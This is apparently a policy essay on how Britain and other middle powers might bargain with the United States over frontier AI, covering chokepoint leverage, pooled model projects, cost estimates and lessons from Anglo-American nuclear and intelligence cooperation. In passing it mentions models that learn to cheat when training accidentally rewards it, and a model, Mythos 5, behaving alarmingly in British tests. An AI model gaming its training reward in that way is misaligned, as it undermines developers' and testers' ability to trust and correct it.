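Threatening to use a chokepoint can do a country more harm than good. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Leicht warned that the United States could respond to an allied challenge on AI by imposing tariffs or by withholding intelligence or help with Ukraine. Earlier in 2026 he had called it "economically suicidal" for countries to use their position in the chip supply chain to try to halt AI development, though he thought desperate governments might do it.

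In the invented bargain, suppose the smaller partner has its scarce asset and expects to end with 9. The larger partner then threatens to retaliate if talks fail, which would reduce the smaller's payoff by 10 and the larger's by 2. Without a deal, the smaller would now have −8 and the larger 22, leaving 26 to split equally. The smaller would end with 5, compared with 4 if it had no scarce asset.

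How far this applies depends on what else an ally needs from the United States. European countries that rely on American help with defence are badly exposed. If they turned to China, they would exchange one dependence for another and lose American protection. Leicht therefore prefers that allies build industries American companies want to work with, so that cutting off those allies would hurt American firms and nobody would have to make a threat.

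The size of the demand matters too. Letting an ally's companies buy the same models as American companies does the United States little harm and earns its developers money. Giving that ally a say over which models those developers may train or release would slow them down relative to their rivals, so the ally would need far more leverage and could expect harsher retaliation.

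## The case for middle powers pooling their efforts

A country that bargains with Washington alone is the more dependent partner, whether it offers testers or chipmaking machines. Advocates of a third approach want middle powers to pool their money, markets and expertise before negotiating. Their proposals range from jointly building a frontier model to sharing what they learn about testing American ones. So far, governments have acted mostly on the cheaper proposals.

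### A jointly built model

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed argument for a joint model. Its 29 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, and the lead drafter, Charles Martinet of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They write about "bridge powers", countries with strong researchers, useful data and some computing power, but too little to stay at the frontier alone.

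They argue for sharing the cost of training AI models, which stays the same however many people use the result. The cost of running a model rises with each user, and each country can pay for its own users. If a training run costs $6.6 billion, as they project for 2028, ten countries could pay $660 million each for a model that one country would otherwise have to fund alone. They propose a few core facilities, to which members would contribute money, computing power, data or staff in return for access. Their precedents include CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and the aircraft maker Airbus.

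Middle powers start from a weak position. The authors estimate that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. They hoped that five European "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 AI chips, would be running by 2027. The European Commission opened the tender only in July 2026, and the first sites are unlikely to operate until about mid-2028, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). The chips would come largely from American companies.

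The talent figures look better. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or currently work in a country other than the United States or China. That count includes a French researcher who has spent ten years at a company in California, so it is a much better guide to whom a partnership might try to recruit than to who would come.

### Access without a say in training

In *Access is Not Safety*, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey add a safety argument. Sophia Hatz, a political scientist at Uppsala University, also co-wrote the blueprint with 28 others, so the paper develops the same case rather than supporting it independently.

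European organisations gained access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June 2026, lost it ten days later on American orders, and regained it in July. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey argue that even uninterrupted access would have left a second problem, because a government that only tests or buys a finished model has no part in how it is trained or how fast the company moves on to the next one. Developers shape a model's behaviour in training by choosing what to reward. Rewarding honesty and admitting uncertainty may produce a different model than accidentally rewarding cheating. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey give the example of Mythos 5, which behaved alarmingly in British tests that July.

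This is a good argument for having control over one's own model. It is weaker as an argument about American models, because OpenAI and Anthropic could keep training them as before and the models could still harm Europeans. Abecassis and colleagues hope that researchers worried about safety might move to the partnership, which would push companies to compete for them, and that members would have more influence in talks on international rules. These indirect effects are plausible but speculative. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey concede that a partnership would not favour safety by default, and governments that had spent heavily to catch up would feel some of the same pressure to hurry.

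Distributed training, in which data centres in different places work on the same model, would let countries combine the chips they have but would not give them any more. Nobody has shown that the newer techniques for doing this work at the scale of the largest models.

### Two estimates of the cost

The blueprint's cost figures run to billions of dollars. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, arrives at about $500 billion over four years. He adds up the bill for a new laboratory able to match the leading American ones:

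| Item | Leicht's estimate, $ billion |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips, in secure data centres | 275–300 |
| Payments and subsidies to limit domestic opposition | 80 |
| Staff, including buying out their shares in American companies | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Rented computing power and existing supercomputers | 25 |
| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
| American AI coding agents for the first 18 months | 3 |
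| Total | 486–511 |

Abecassis and colleagues projected that the cost of a leading training run would rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of a leading chip cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. Buying one such cluster in each of the four years would cost about $40 billion, roughly a seventh of what Leicht budgets for chips and data centres.

Most of the gap arises because the two estimates count different things. A laboratory runs many experiments and failed attempts for every model it releases, and its AI agents use computing power too. Leicht includes all of this, along with salaries and the cost of keeping voters' support. The blueprint states that its figures cover one run or one cluster, leave out talent, and are not annual budgets, so its $6.6 billion figure is not an estimate of the cost of joining the frontier. It also agrees that no single bridge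 power could sustain a full frontier programme.

The rest of the gap comes from a real disagreement. Abecassis and colleagues think clever methods and a narrower focus could bring a partnership to or near the frontier without matching American spending. They cite DeepSeek and Mistral, which got fairly close for less money. Leicht thinks only the expensive, proven method is worth pursuing, and that a model merely near the frontier would not serve the partnership's purpose.

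Both estimates are rough. Leicht warns that his chip figures could be off by a lot. The blueprint's projections may be low, since it puts the cost of a training run at $1.15 billion but notes that Anthropic's chief executive expected runs costing $5–10 billion by 2026.

### Why treasuries might refuse

Even if the European Union alone paid the full $500 billion over four years, it would spend $125 billion a year, less than 1% of its annual output. Leicht accepts that rich democracies could find the money, as they did in the pandemic and the energy crisis.

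He doubts that they would. Finance ministers would have to stake their reputations on a technical bet that most of them consider speculative. He guesses that the project might need two years to deploy a frontier model and would then need subsidies, and perhaps rules steering local companies towards its products, because American developers already have the customers. AI may also grow less popular in the meantime. Current spending is far smaller. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* finds that the United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of disclosed public and other investment in national AI projects, and that outside the ten biggest spenders a country's total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars.

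Leicht also rejects a cheaper project, which would produce a "fast-follower", a developer that stays some months behind the leaders. He argues that a fast-follower will not protect anyone if Washington withholds the best models, and that importing models is cheaper if Washington shares them. guywj replies in *The Future's Not Set* that this reasoning risks becoming a case for doing nothing.

The reply is partly persuasive. A model several months behind the frontier would not stop an attacker who had a better one, but it could keep hospitals and ministries running if access to American models were cut off, and it would limit what American suppliers could charge. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* recommends that a coalition fund a shared open model one or two steps behind the frontier to keep the market competitive. Leicht accepts that models behind the frontier have some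 of these benefits and would encourage their development through ordinary economic policy, but he objects to calling this sovereignty.

### Defection and retaliation

Besides the problem of money, the United States would have reasons to stop a joint model and several ways to do it. The easiest might be to persuade members to leave one at a time. Leicht thinks Britain, Japan and South Korea depend too much on American security guarantees to be reliable members, which leaves the EU, Canada and Australia as likely founders. Washington could offer any of them data centres and an exemption from export controls in return for leaving.

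Suppose ten countries each expect to gain 3 from a project that needs at least eight of them. Washington could end the project, and destroy gains of 30, by offering three members slightly more than 3 each to leave, or little more than 9 in total. Leicht's remedy is to have members commit resources they cannot take back. If each member lost a deposit worth 5 by leaving, the three offers would have to total more than 24. The remedy works only if governments agree to it at the start, when they are least sure of the project.

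Washington could also cut off the supply of chips, most of which come from one American company, Nvidia. Nvidia would like more customers and might lobby for the sale. If that failed, the coalition could use Leicht's threat over lithography machines, but it would then be using up its best bargaining asset to protect the project. Losing access to American coding agents would also slow a new laboratory, since they already do much of the work in leading ones.

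The tariffs and cuts in intelligence-sharing that Leicht fears would be even harder to withstand, because voters care more about trade and defence than about frontier models. Even a much milder project would probably provoke a reaction. Brookings expects that Washington might attach conditions to chip licences, tighten cloud contracts, use security ties to discourage countries from joining, or impose trade measures on semiconductors.

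### Sharing purchases and warnings

Brookings proposes an alternative it calls "modular sovereignty". Countries would pool what needs scale, including large training runs, computing infrastructure, testing and some data, and keep national control over how they use AI. Members would still buy from American suppliers and could use cheap Chinese open-weight models where that was safe. The aim is to have enough options that no single supplier or government can dictate terms.

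The proposal concentrates on AI in factories, robots and infrastructure, where American companies are less entrenched. Chinese firms are strong there and hard to beat on price, so Brookings would start with hospitals, power grids, railways and similar systems, where a regulator may refuse a Chinese controller no matter how cheap it is.

Governments would create the market by each promising to spend a fixed share of their purchases in certain categories on qualifying AI systems for a set number of years. Companies could borrow against those contracts, build the systems and learn from running them. European suppliers could bid for Japanese and South Korean contracts, and Japanese and South Korean suppliers could bid for European ones. Brookings points out that EU public bodies spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, works and services, compared with up to €10 billion of public money for the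 gigafactories. The comparison overstates the potential market, since most of the €2 trillion pays for things unrelated to AI, and trade rules limit how far governments can favour particular suppliers.

Brookings takes its main lesson from two European projects. Airbus had launch customers with binding orders and a company responsible for delivery. Gaia-X, an attempt at a shared European cloud, had a standards association, little capital and no single product, and it never produced a rival to the American providers.

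Although the aims are modest, Brookings estimates that they would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, which is close to Leicht's total. It admits that the most plausible European and national funds amount to tens of billions. Unlike in Leicht's case, partial success would still be worthwhile, because a shared data centre or a railway control system is useful even if the rest is never built. Brookings suggests beginning with Noetra, a Japanese project with 44 investors that aims to build AI models for robots. Noetra's planned cluster would use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so even this first step would depend on American exports.

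Cooperation against cyber-attacks needs far less money. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) concludes from earlier cyber crises that middle powers are stronger together. Attackers can use the same software flaw in many countries on the same day, so the first government to find it can save the others time by warning them, without losing anything itself.

### What governments have agreed

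In April 2026, Liz Kendall, Britain's technology secretary, said the country would work with France, Germany and Canada on AI security (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). UK AISI's tests had just shown that Anthropic's Mythos model could exploit security weaknesses, and Kendall said many other countries wanted to learn from the work. Britain planned to publish best practice on evaluating models at a meeting of AI security institutes in July.

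The most concrete result so far is the UK's partnership with Canada. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), dated 13 October, renews a partnership from May 2024. Both governments will work on compatible security standards and look for areas where common international standards are needed. They will share more information, using Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports, and exchange lessons on making their societies more resilient. Their experts will regularly discuss what frontier models can do, new risks and testing methods.

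Britain and Canada are still only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, the parts of their agreement that would have British and Canadian testers work on the same model. Britain's April 2024 memorandum with the United States had already provided for joint testing and transfers of experts. The October announcement gives no budget or deadline and does not mention sharing access to models. The two governments have agreed to keep talking in a more organised way, which is useful for institutes that face the same problems but gives neither country new leverage over developers.

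### Whether pooling replaces the American tie

Hardly anyone who recommends pooling wants Britain to give up its relationship with the United States. Kendall said working with other middle powers should not be seen as weakening it. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) urges Britain to "pool what you can", for example by agreeing common cloud standards within NATO so that allies can buy together. It also accepts that the frontier models and most of the computing power are American. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (October 2026) calls on Britain to help other middle powers cooperate. Leicht's joint laboratory is the exception, because he designed it for a world in which the relationship with the United States has already failed.

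Pooling could also improve Britain's terms with Washington. British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* says Britain should use its standing among middle powers, among other assets, to gain leverage over Washington and the AI laboratories. A developer that shuts out UK AISI loses one team of testers, but it would also risk losing customers if a dozen governments bought AI together and required the same tests. This would require the governments to act together even at some disadvantage to themselves, and nothing they have signed with one another so far obliges them to.

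Washington may not accept its partners joining a middle-power project as well. Japan, South Korea and the EU have all joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported in August 2026, which warns that countries cannot combine that commitment with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The likely target was a new Chinese-led AI organisation, and it is unclear whether the department ever meant to send the letter. But the draft does not name China, and its wording is broad enough to cover a middle-power project.

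Pooling is particularly difficult for Britain. Other middle powers want its knowledge of unreleased models, among other things, and it has that knowledge because American companies give it access. Britain can share its own methods and software, but passing on findings about an unreleased model would probably need the developer's consent. It can send sensitive reports to Canada through the Five Eyes alliance, but France and Germany are not members. If the United States cut off access to the models, Britain would have less to offer its other partners just when it needed them most.

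## Does technical skill earn lasting access? The nuclear record since 1940

Whichever approach a middle power chooses, it will probably still depend on American technology that Washington can withhold. Britain has been in that position over nuclear weapons for more than eighty years. It helped start the American bomb project, lost access to the results, regained it after twelve years, and has relied on American help for its nuclear forces ever since. Both supporters and critics of close technical partnership can cite this history. For AI, the important question is why Britain lost access and then regained it.

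### An early lead

In September 1940 Henry Tizard, a scientific adviser to the British government, led a mission to Washington to hand over some of Britain's best military secrets. The most valuable was the cavity magnetron, a device that made radar precise, and small enough to fit in an aircraft. Britain shared these secrets without first negotiating what it would get in return. It was short of factories and hoped that American industry would mass-produce what British laboratories had invented. With radar, this worked well for both countries.

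British skill in uranium research did not earn lasting access. In the summer of 1941 the MAUD committee, a group of British scientists, concluded that a uranium bomb would work and could be ready in time to affect the war. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, took the findings to President Roosevelt on 9 October and received permission to explore what construction would require, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), in *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project*, credits the British with prodding the United States into serious action. The British influenced American policy, since the Americans had been researching uranium without committing themselves to a bomb.

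Britain had never been in a stronger position, but it made little use of the advantage. Roosevelt suggested a joint effort that same month, but the British believed their own project was ahead and answered coolly. Within a year the Americans had overtaken them. In December 1942, *Present Status and Future Program* (Bush, 1942) requested at least $315 million to continue the project, a sum Britain could not match in wartime.

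Churchill and Roosevelt agreed in June 1942 to share everything but put nothing in writing. According to the International Churchill Society (2013), this allowed the Americans who ran the project to be unaware of the policy, or to pretend to be.

James Conant, the president of Harvard and a close colleague of Bush, then argued for cutting Britain out. In a letter of 14 December 1942, which Wellerstein reproduces, he wrote that allies should share military secrets only to help win the current war. Britain was not producing the material for a bomb, so knowing how to produce it would not help Britain fight. He added that keeping the information at home would make secrecy easier.

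Conant considered what the United States would lose. Canada might refuse to supply heavy water, which certain reactors need, but he thought that would only be a nuisance. He worried more that Canada might withhold uranium ore, because the Americans were not yet sure of their own supplies. He expected the British to be displeased, but he gave little weight to losing their scientists.

He was wrong about the scientists. Wellerstein notes that the British who later went to Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, made major contributions to the bomb. But a partner's leverage depends on what the other side believes it would lose without the partnership, and in 1942 the Americans believed they would lose little. By February 1943 Churchill was complaining, in *Prime Minister Churchill to the President’s Special Assistant (Hopkins)*, that the American War Department wanted reports on British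 experiments "while refusing altogether any information about theirs".

### The Quebec Agreement

Churchill kept pressing Roosevelt in person, and in August 1943 the two men signed a secret agreement in Quebec. They promised never to use the bomb against each other, never to use it against anyone else "without each other's consent", and never to pass information to third parties unless both agreed. On paper, the consent clause gave Britain a veto over American use of the bomb. Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943) gives the full text.

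In return, Britain let the American president set the terms for any postwar commercial benefits. It also accepted different rules for sharing information. Scientists in the two countries who worked on the same part of the project would exchange information fully. For the design and operation of large plants, the two governments would make special arrangements where these would speed up the work.

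That second rule mattered because the Americans were furthest ahead in the plants. General Leslie Groves ran the American project, and his biographer, Robert Norris, explains in a comment on Wellerstein's article that the rule gave Groves the language he needed to withhold information. The British were almost completely shut out of Hanford, the site that made plutonium, although they learned much about plutonium at Los Alamos.

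The veto was never seriously tested. In July 1945 British representatives on the joint committee overseeing the agreement consented to the use of the bomb against Japan, so the episode does not show whether a British refusal would have stopped the Americans.

### Peace and the McMahon Act

In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full collaboration on atomic energy should continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments decided to end it. Roosevelt did not show the document to any of his advisers, according to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*. When he died in April 1945, his successor, Harry Truman, did not know about it, and American officials had to ask the British for a photocopy.

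Truman made his own promise that November, signing a short memorandum with the British and Canadian prime ministers that called for "full and effective cooperation". Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department paper from the early 1950s, describes what followed. Britain asked for help with its own plutonium reactors, but the Americans worried about putting such plants in a country so exposed to attack. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, complained that the Americans cooperated readily over uranium, which benefited them, but much less where Britain would benefit. Truman replied that the memorandum covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him it meant anything more.

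Congress settled the matter in August 1946 with the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act after its Senate sponsor. The act, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946), forbade exchanging information with other nations about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. It also restricted all data on making weapons, producing their fuel and generating atomic power. An American who passed such data to help another country, even an ally, risked up to 20 years in prison. Roosevelt and Truman had not told Congress as a whole about the Quebec Agreement, so most legislators who voted for the act did not know that it conflicted with a promise to Britain.

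### Trading the veto for information

Britain still had uranium. Under a July 1946 arrangement, it split new ore equally with the United States, and by late 1947 it had built up about 3,200 tons while the American bomb programme was running short. Britain's stockpile was what AI policy would now call a chokepoint, or close to one.

By then, senior members of Congress had learned of the British veto and wanted it removed. American negotiators set out to end the veto and get the ore. The British cabinet had instructed its negotiators not to ship any of their stockpile. According to Lovett's (1948) draft testimony, *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, the Americans persuaded the British to relent by arguing that no Western country could feel secure if American bomb production faltered. Britain was also short of dollars, and Congress was considering the Marshall Plan for aid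 to Europe.

In January 1948 the three governments agreed the *Modus Vivendi*, an informal arrangement that avoided a Senate vote. Britain gave up its veto. The United States received all the ore from the Belgian Congo for two years and could draw on much of the British stockpile if it needed more. In return, the Americans would exchange information in nine areas, including health and safety, radioisotopes and the detection of distant nuclear explosions. Lovett told Congress, "We stand to learn more than we give."

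This episode weakens the case for bargaining with scarce assets as much as the case for technical partnership. Britain had skilled scientists and ore that the Americans badly wanted, but it still made a poor bargain because it depended on the United States for money and protection. The detection work did help to keep the two countries cooperating on atomic intelligence while cooperation on weapons design was frozen.

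Attlee tried to regain some say over the use of the bomb during the Korean War. Jessup (1950), in *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)*, recorded that Truman promised not to consider using it without consulting Britain, but refused to put the promise in writing because a man's word was either good or it was not. American officials then kept the promise out of the agreed record. The British deleted it from the minutes they exchanged with the Americans but kept it in their own copy.

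### How access returned

Britain carried on alone and exploded its first atomic bomb off the coast of Australia on 3 October 1952. The UK Defence Journal presents the test as a sign that Britain would master the technology without American help. The reward, American cooperation, came slowly. As Eisenhower (1954) explained in *Statement by the President Upon Signing the Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, a new American law let allies have information for training their forces and judging what an enemy could do. The law still withheld weapon designs.

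In May and June 1957 Britain tested its first hydrogen bombs over the Pacific, with disappointing yields of 0.3 and 0.2 megatons. On 4 October the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and showed that it would soon be able to hit American cities with missiles. Harold Macmillan, now prime minister, wrote to President Eisenhower within a week to propose pooling their efforts. When they met in Washington later that month, Eisenhower agreed to ask Congress to change the law. Britain's first fully successful hydrogen bomb test came on 8 November, about two weeks after the meeting.

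Congress passed the amendment in the summer of 1958. The wording survives in the U.S. Code's *Access to Restricted Data*. Before the United States can share data on nuclear weapons with another country, four conditions must hold:

1. The country needs the data to improve its ability to design, develop or make weapons.
2. It "has made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons".
3. It is making substantial and material contributions to mutual defence.
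4. The president determines that sharing will promote American security without unreasonable risk.

The law does not mention Britain, but no other ally had a bomb at the time. The amendment became law on 2 July, and the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement the next day.

Their weapons scientists met that August and September. The Americans had expected to do most of the teaching, and some were surprised by how much the British knew, particularly about boosting, a way of getting a larger explosion from the same amount of nuclear fuel. British skill therefore affected what happened inside the partnership. It also led Britain to give up part of its independence by adopting a version of an American design instead of widely deploying its own hydrogen bomb.

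### What the Mutual Defence Agreement provides

The United Nations' *Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy* (1959) gives the text that the two governments signed in 1958. Its main terms were:

- **Information.** The two sides would share what both judged necessary for defence planning, training, assessing enemies and matching weapons to the aircraft or missiles that carried them. Each would also share weapons data that it judged the other needed to improve its own designs.
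- **Submarines.** The United States would let an American company sell Britain one complete nuclear propulsion plant for a submarine, with fuel for ten years.
- **Limits.** Neither side would transfer actual weapons. Each could use what it received only for defence plans in the interests of both countries.
- **Third parties.** Neither could pass the other's secrets to another country without permission, unless the other had already shared the same information with that country.
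- **Discretion.** Each side had to share only if it decided that doing so would promote its own security without unreasonable risk.
- **Ending.** The agreement would last until both sides ended it. Either could leave the section on information after ten years, and then at the end of any five-year period, with a year's notice.

After the first ten years, the termination clause gave Britain between one and six years' warning before the United States could formally leave the information section, depending on when in a five-year period the notice came. But the discretion clause allowed American officials to withhold a particular design immediately, without leaving the section.

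A second agreement in May 1959 added transfers of nuclear materials and other items. Macmillan told parliament that the agreement could take effect only after lying before Congress for sixty days, according to Hansard's *Atomic Energy (Anglo-American Agreement)* (1959). Unlike the rest of the treaty, the provision for these transfers had an expiry date, which the two governments kept extending.

In 2024 the United States and the United Kingdom removed the end date for American transfers of enriched uranium from their Mutual Defense Agreement. The earlier text provided for transfers at agreed times "prior to December 31, 2024", according to *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024) from IPFM, a panel of independent experts on nuclear materials. The change took effect on 14 November 2024, nine days after Donald Trump won his second term. The Ministry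 of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement* adds that the two governments will settle disagreements through consultation, without any outside body. The Department of Energy's *The U.S.-U.K. Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024) calls the agreement the most comprehensive of its kind that the United States has with any country.

The permanent treaty gives Britain a framework for requesting uranium but does not guarantee supply, because the quantities, times and terms of the transfers remain "as may be agreed".

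### Skybolt, Nassau and Polaris

Sharing warhead designs did not give Britain a way to deliver the warheads. In 1960 it cancelled its own ballistic missile, Blue Streak, and arranged to buy Skybolt, an American missile to be launched from bombers. Around the same time it let American submarines armed with Polaris missiles use a base at Holy Loch in Scotland.

Two years later the Kennedy administration cancelled Skybolt. The missile was expensive, it had failed in tests, and the United States, unlike Britain, had other weapons that could do the job. The decision made sense for the American armed forces, but as a side effect it nearly ended Britain's independent deterrent. Britain's usefulness as a nuclear partner gave it no say in the choice.

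At Nassau in December 1962, Kennedy promised Macmillan Polaris missiles, a better weapon than the one Britain had lost. Britain would build the submarines and warheads and assign the force to NATO, but could use it independently when its supreme national interests were at stake. The Polaris Sales Agreement followed in April 1963. Stoddart's *The 1958 Mutual Defence Agreement and the 1980 Trident Decision* describes it as an extension of the arrangements under the 1958 treaty. Britain later used the sales agreement to buy Trident, the missile its submarines carry now.

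Technical skill explains little of the Nassau deal. An American decision had caused political trouble for the British government, which had given the United States a submarine base. Kennedy might not have offered missiles to a less important ally.

### Why contribution counted in 1958

The British had valuable knowledge in 1941, a strong delegation at Los Alamos in 1944 and a working bomb in 1952, but they gained full access only in 1958, after two things had changed.

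One reason the United States resumed sharing nuclear secrets with Britain was that it now had more to lose by refusing. In 1942 Conant was willing to do without the British because he thought the Americans would finish the bomb without them. After Sputnik, American leaders wanted allied bases, bombers and scientists, and they were about to station missiles in England. It made little sense to have a close ally spend scarce money rediscovering American secrets. Britain's scientists were now only part of its contribution, which also included its weapons, territory and armed forces.

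Legal backing also mattered. Between 1942 and 1950 American presidents made at least five promises to share or consult: the spoken understanding of 1942, the Quebec Agreement, the 1944 paper, Truman's memorandum of 1945 and his assurance to Attlee in 1950. None had the backing of Congress, and by 1951 none was in force in the form the British had understood. The 1958 treaty rested on a statute that Congress had written for the purpose, so a new president could not claim to be unaware of it. A formal basis is not always necessary. The informal *Modus Vivendi* governed relations for years, but it suited the Americans, who had little reason to break it.

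"Substantial progress" can also be read in a way less flattering to Britain. A country that already knows how to build a bomb learns less from each secret it receives, so sharing with it does less to spread nuclear weapons. On this reading, Britain's bomb made sharing less risky for the United States, but did not much increase what the Americans would lose by refusing. The bomb probably had both effects. The difference matters for AI because skill that only makes sharing less risky helps a country get access without giving it leverage.

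Historians have proposed other explanations for the 1958 treaty. Sputnik accounts for the timing better than the British tests do, since Eisenhower made his promise when the hydrogen bomb programme had produced only disappointing results. But the requirement of "substantial progress" explains why only Britain got the treaty, even though Sputnik frightened every American ally.

Personal ties mattered too. Eisenhower and Macmillan had worked together in North Africa during the war, and Eisenhower thought the McMahon Act had been a mistake. Scientists, officers and officials in both countries who wanted to restore cooperation helped them. William Penney, who led the British bomb programme, reportedly learned a good deal over dinner with former colleagues from Los Alamos. Yet Churchill and Roosevelt were at least as close, and their understandings did not last after Roosevelt's death. The cooperation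 that came from personal ties seems to have lasted when it was written into law.

Spy scandals help to explain the delay. In February 1946, while Congress was working on the McMahon Act, Canada exposed a Soviet spy ring that included the British physicist Alan Nunn May. In early 1950 the arrest of Klaus Fuchs, who had spied for the Soviet Union while on the British team at Los Alamos, ended promising talks on closer cooperation. But Conant had proposed cutting Britain out years before either man was caught, and Britain and the United States kept sharing intercepted communications under the 1946 UKUSA Agreement throughout. The scandals also cannot explain why access returned, because nothing about them had changed by 1958.

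France exploded a bomb in 1960, which was substantial progress by most standards, but it never got a comparable treaty. An ally that wanted American weapons data needed both a bomb and a president who wanted to share. Washington trusted Charles de Gaulle's France much less than Macmillan's Britain.

### What access did for influence

After 1958 Britain had far more access than it had in 1943 but less formal say over American weapons, because it never recovered the veto. The nearest it came was the Murphy–Dean Agreement of June 1958, which set out how the two governments would consult before using American nuclear forces based in Britain, or British forces carrying American warheads. According to the history *A matter of joint decision*, later presidents and prime ministers updated and reaffirmed the agreement. Britain could ask for this because the bombers were based at British airfields,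 and the agreement did not cover American weapons based elsewhere.

This part of the record weighs most against the hope that early access to AI models will turn into a say over them. Britain wanted its own deterrent at a price it could afford, and the partnership provided one. The Ministry of Defence still credits it with greatly reducing British costs. Influence over what the Americans built was at most a secondary aim, and the Skybolt affair suggests Britain had little of it.

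### How far the comparison with AI holds

The American government owned its nuclear secrets, and the McMahon Act made a federal commission the owner of all the material that could fuel a bomb and nearly all the plants that made it. The government could therefore share what it owned once the president and Congress agreed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, however, own their models. A treaty modelled on the Mutual Defence Agreement could commit Washington to share its own test results and not to obstruct British testing, but it could not promise Britain a model unless the companies agreed or Congress gave the government power to require it.

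Private ownership has helped Britain as well. Congress has passed no equivalent of the McMahon Act for AI, so British testers could start work based on the companies' informal promises. Because those promises were informal, the arrangement was also easy to interrupt in autumn 2026.

Britain also had a weapon of its own. The freeze that began in 1946 hurt the British programme but did not stop it, because British scientists could build reactors and test bombs without American permission. Britain therefore had a decent fallback. Today it has no leading frontier model of its own. If UK AISI lost access to American models, it could still test open-weight ones. That would keep its staff in practice, but it would learn little about the systems that worry ministers most.

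Technical knowledge also goes out of date faster in AI. What Britain learned about warheads in 1958 stayed useful for decades, while a tester's findings about a frontier model are outdated within months, as the developer releases the next one. Britain could withstand a twelve-year break in nuclear cooperation, but in AI a break of a few weeks can cover the whole period before a release.

Supporters of the partnership could reply that the bomb mattered in 1958 mainly as proof that Britain understood weapons well enough to be worth talking to. On this argument, a record of finding flaws in frontier models could show a similar understanding of AI.

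NonPro Archive's *The Shifting Dynamics of UK-US Nuclear Weapons Cooperation* (2024) describes a September 1987 memo to the defence secretary in which British officials assessed how easily the United States could withdraw its help. They concluded that the exchange of information was "very much dependent on a US assessment of UK credibility". They also recalled that the Americans had withdrawn support on everything except basic technology between 1963 and 1971, a period the article links to a halt in British nuclear testing. If that is right, a treaty alone did not keep information flowing, and Britain had to keep showing that it had something to contribute.

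The evidence is weaker than it looks. The halt was not complete, since Britain carried out tests in Nevada in 1964 and 1965. Polaris missiles also kept arriving through the years of reduced cooperation, so Britain's access was more secure under a sales contract than when it depended on American discretion. The 1987 memo found the American obligations under that contract as secure as Britain could reasonably expect. NonPro Archive itself concludes that politics, not technical standing, now drives the cooperation.

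Even so, the bill that would establish CAISI in law could include a clause like the 1958 one, allowing CAISI to share methods, results and classified threat information with allies whose own institutes have made substantial progress in testing. Britain would qualify now, as it did then. A later administration that wanted to stop sharing would have to change the law or openly decline to use it. The arrangement would still not cover the companies' models.

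In 1952 Britain could prove its nuclear skill with a device it had built itself, tested on an island off Australia. UK AISI, however, can prove its skill on the newest models only if an American company supplies one, so an interruption in access would also gradually weaken the credibility that is supposed to restore it. Britain's nuclear programme had the same weakness after 1962, when it moved its tests to Nevada and needed American permission to hold them.

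## How far do AI agreements resemble the intelligence alliance?

Britain and the United States have shared intelligence since the Second World War with only partial interruptions, whereas their nuclear cooperation stopped for twelve years. Intelligence sharing is therefore the more encouraging precedent for AI, even though its legal basis is much weaker. In April 2024 the Financial Times reported that the new agreement between the British and American AI safety institutes was modelled on the intelligence partnership.

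The alliance shares signals intelligence, which is information from intercepted communications. GCHQ collects it for Britain and the National Security Agency (NSA) for the United States.

### How the UKUSA Agreement works

The two countries signed the agreement on 5 March 1946 and did not publish the text until 2010. The current version is still secret. Privacy International, a campaign group, sued American agencies for documents in 2017 but obtained appendices only up to 1961, according to its *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* (2018). The best guide to the current version is therefore a revised text that NSA and GCHQ officials informally agreed in October 1956. It is in the same declassified file as NSA's *Amendment to the Appendices to the UKUSA Agreement* (1955).

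By default, each agency gives the other its raw intercepts, finished intelligence and technical material "continuously, currently, and without request", and tells it about its activities, priorities and plans. The 1946 version of the agreement already made sharing the default and included a promise not to spy on each other, according to Newsday's *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published*.

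The rules on exceptions depend on the material. An agency can withhold intercepts and decoded messages only if the other side agrees. It can withhold a method or technique without agreement, but it has to notify its partner and describe the method or technique well enough to convey its significance. Both sides promised to keep exceptions to an absolute minimum. As a result, neither has to ask for intelligence, and each should know roughly what it is missing.

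The division of labour was looser than accounts of the alliance often suggest. Officials thought that giving one country sole responsibility for a major task was "undesirable and impracticable" as a main principle. The agencies instead exchanged proposals for reducing duplication and kept sharing raw intercepts, regardless of which one led a task. This took more resources than strict specialisation, but it let each side check the other's work and carry on alone if necessary.

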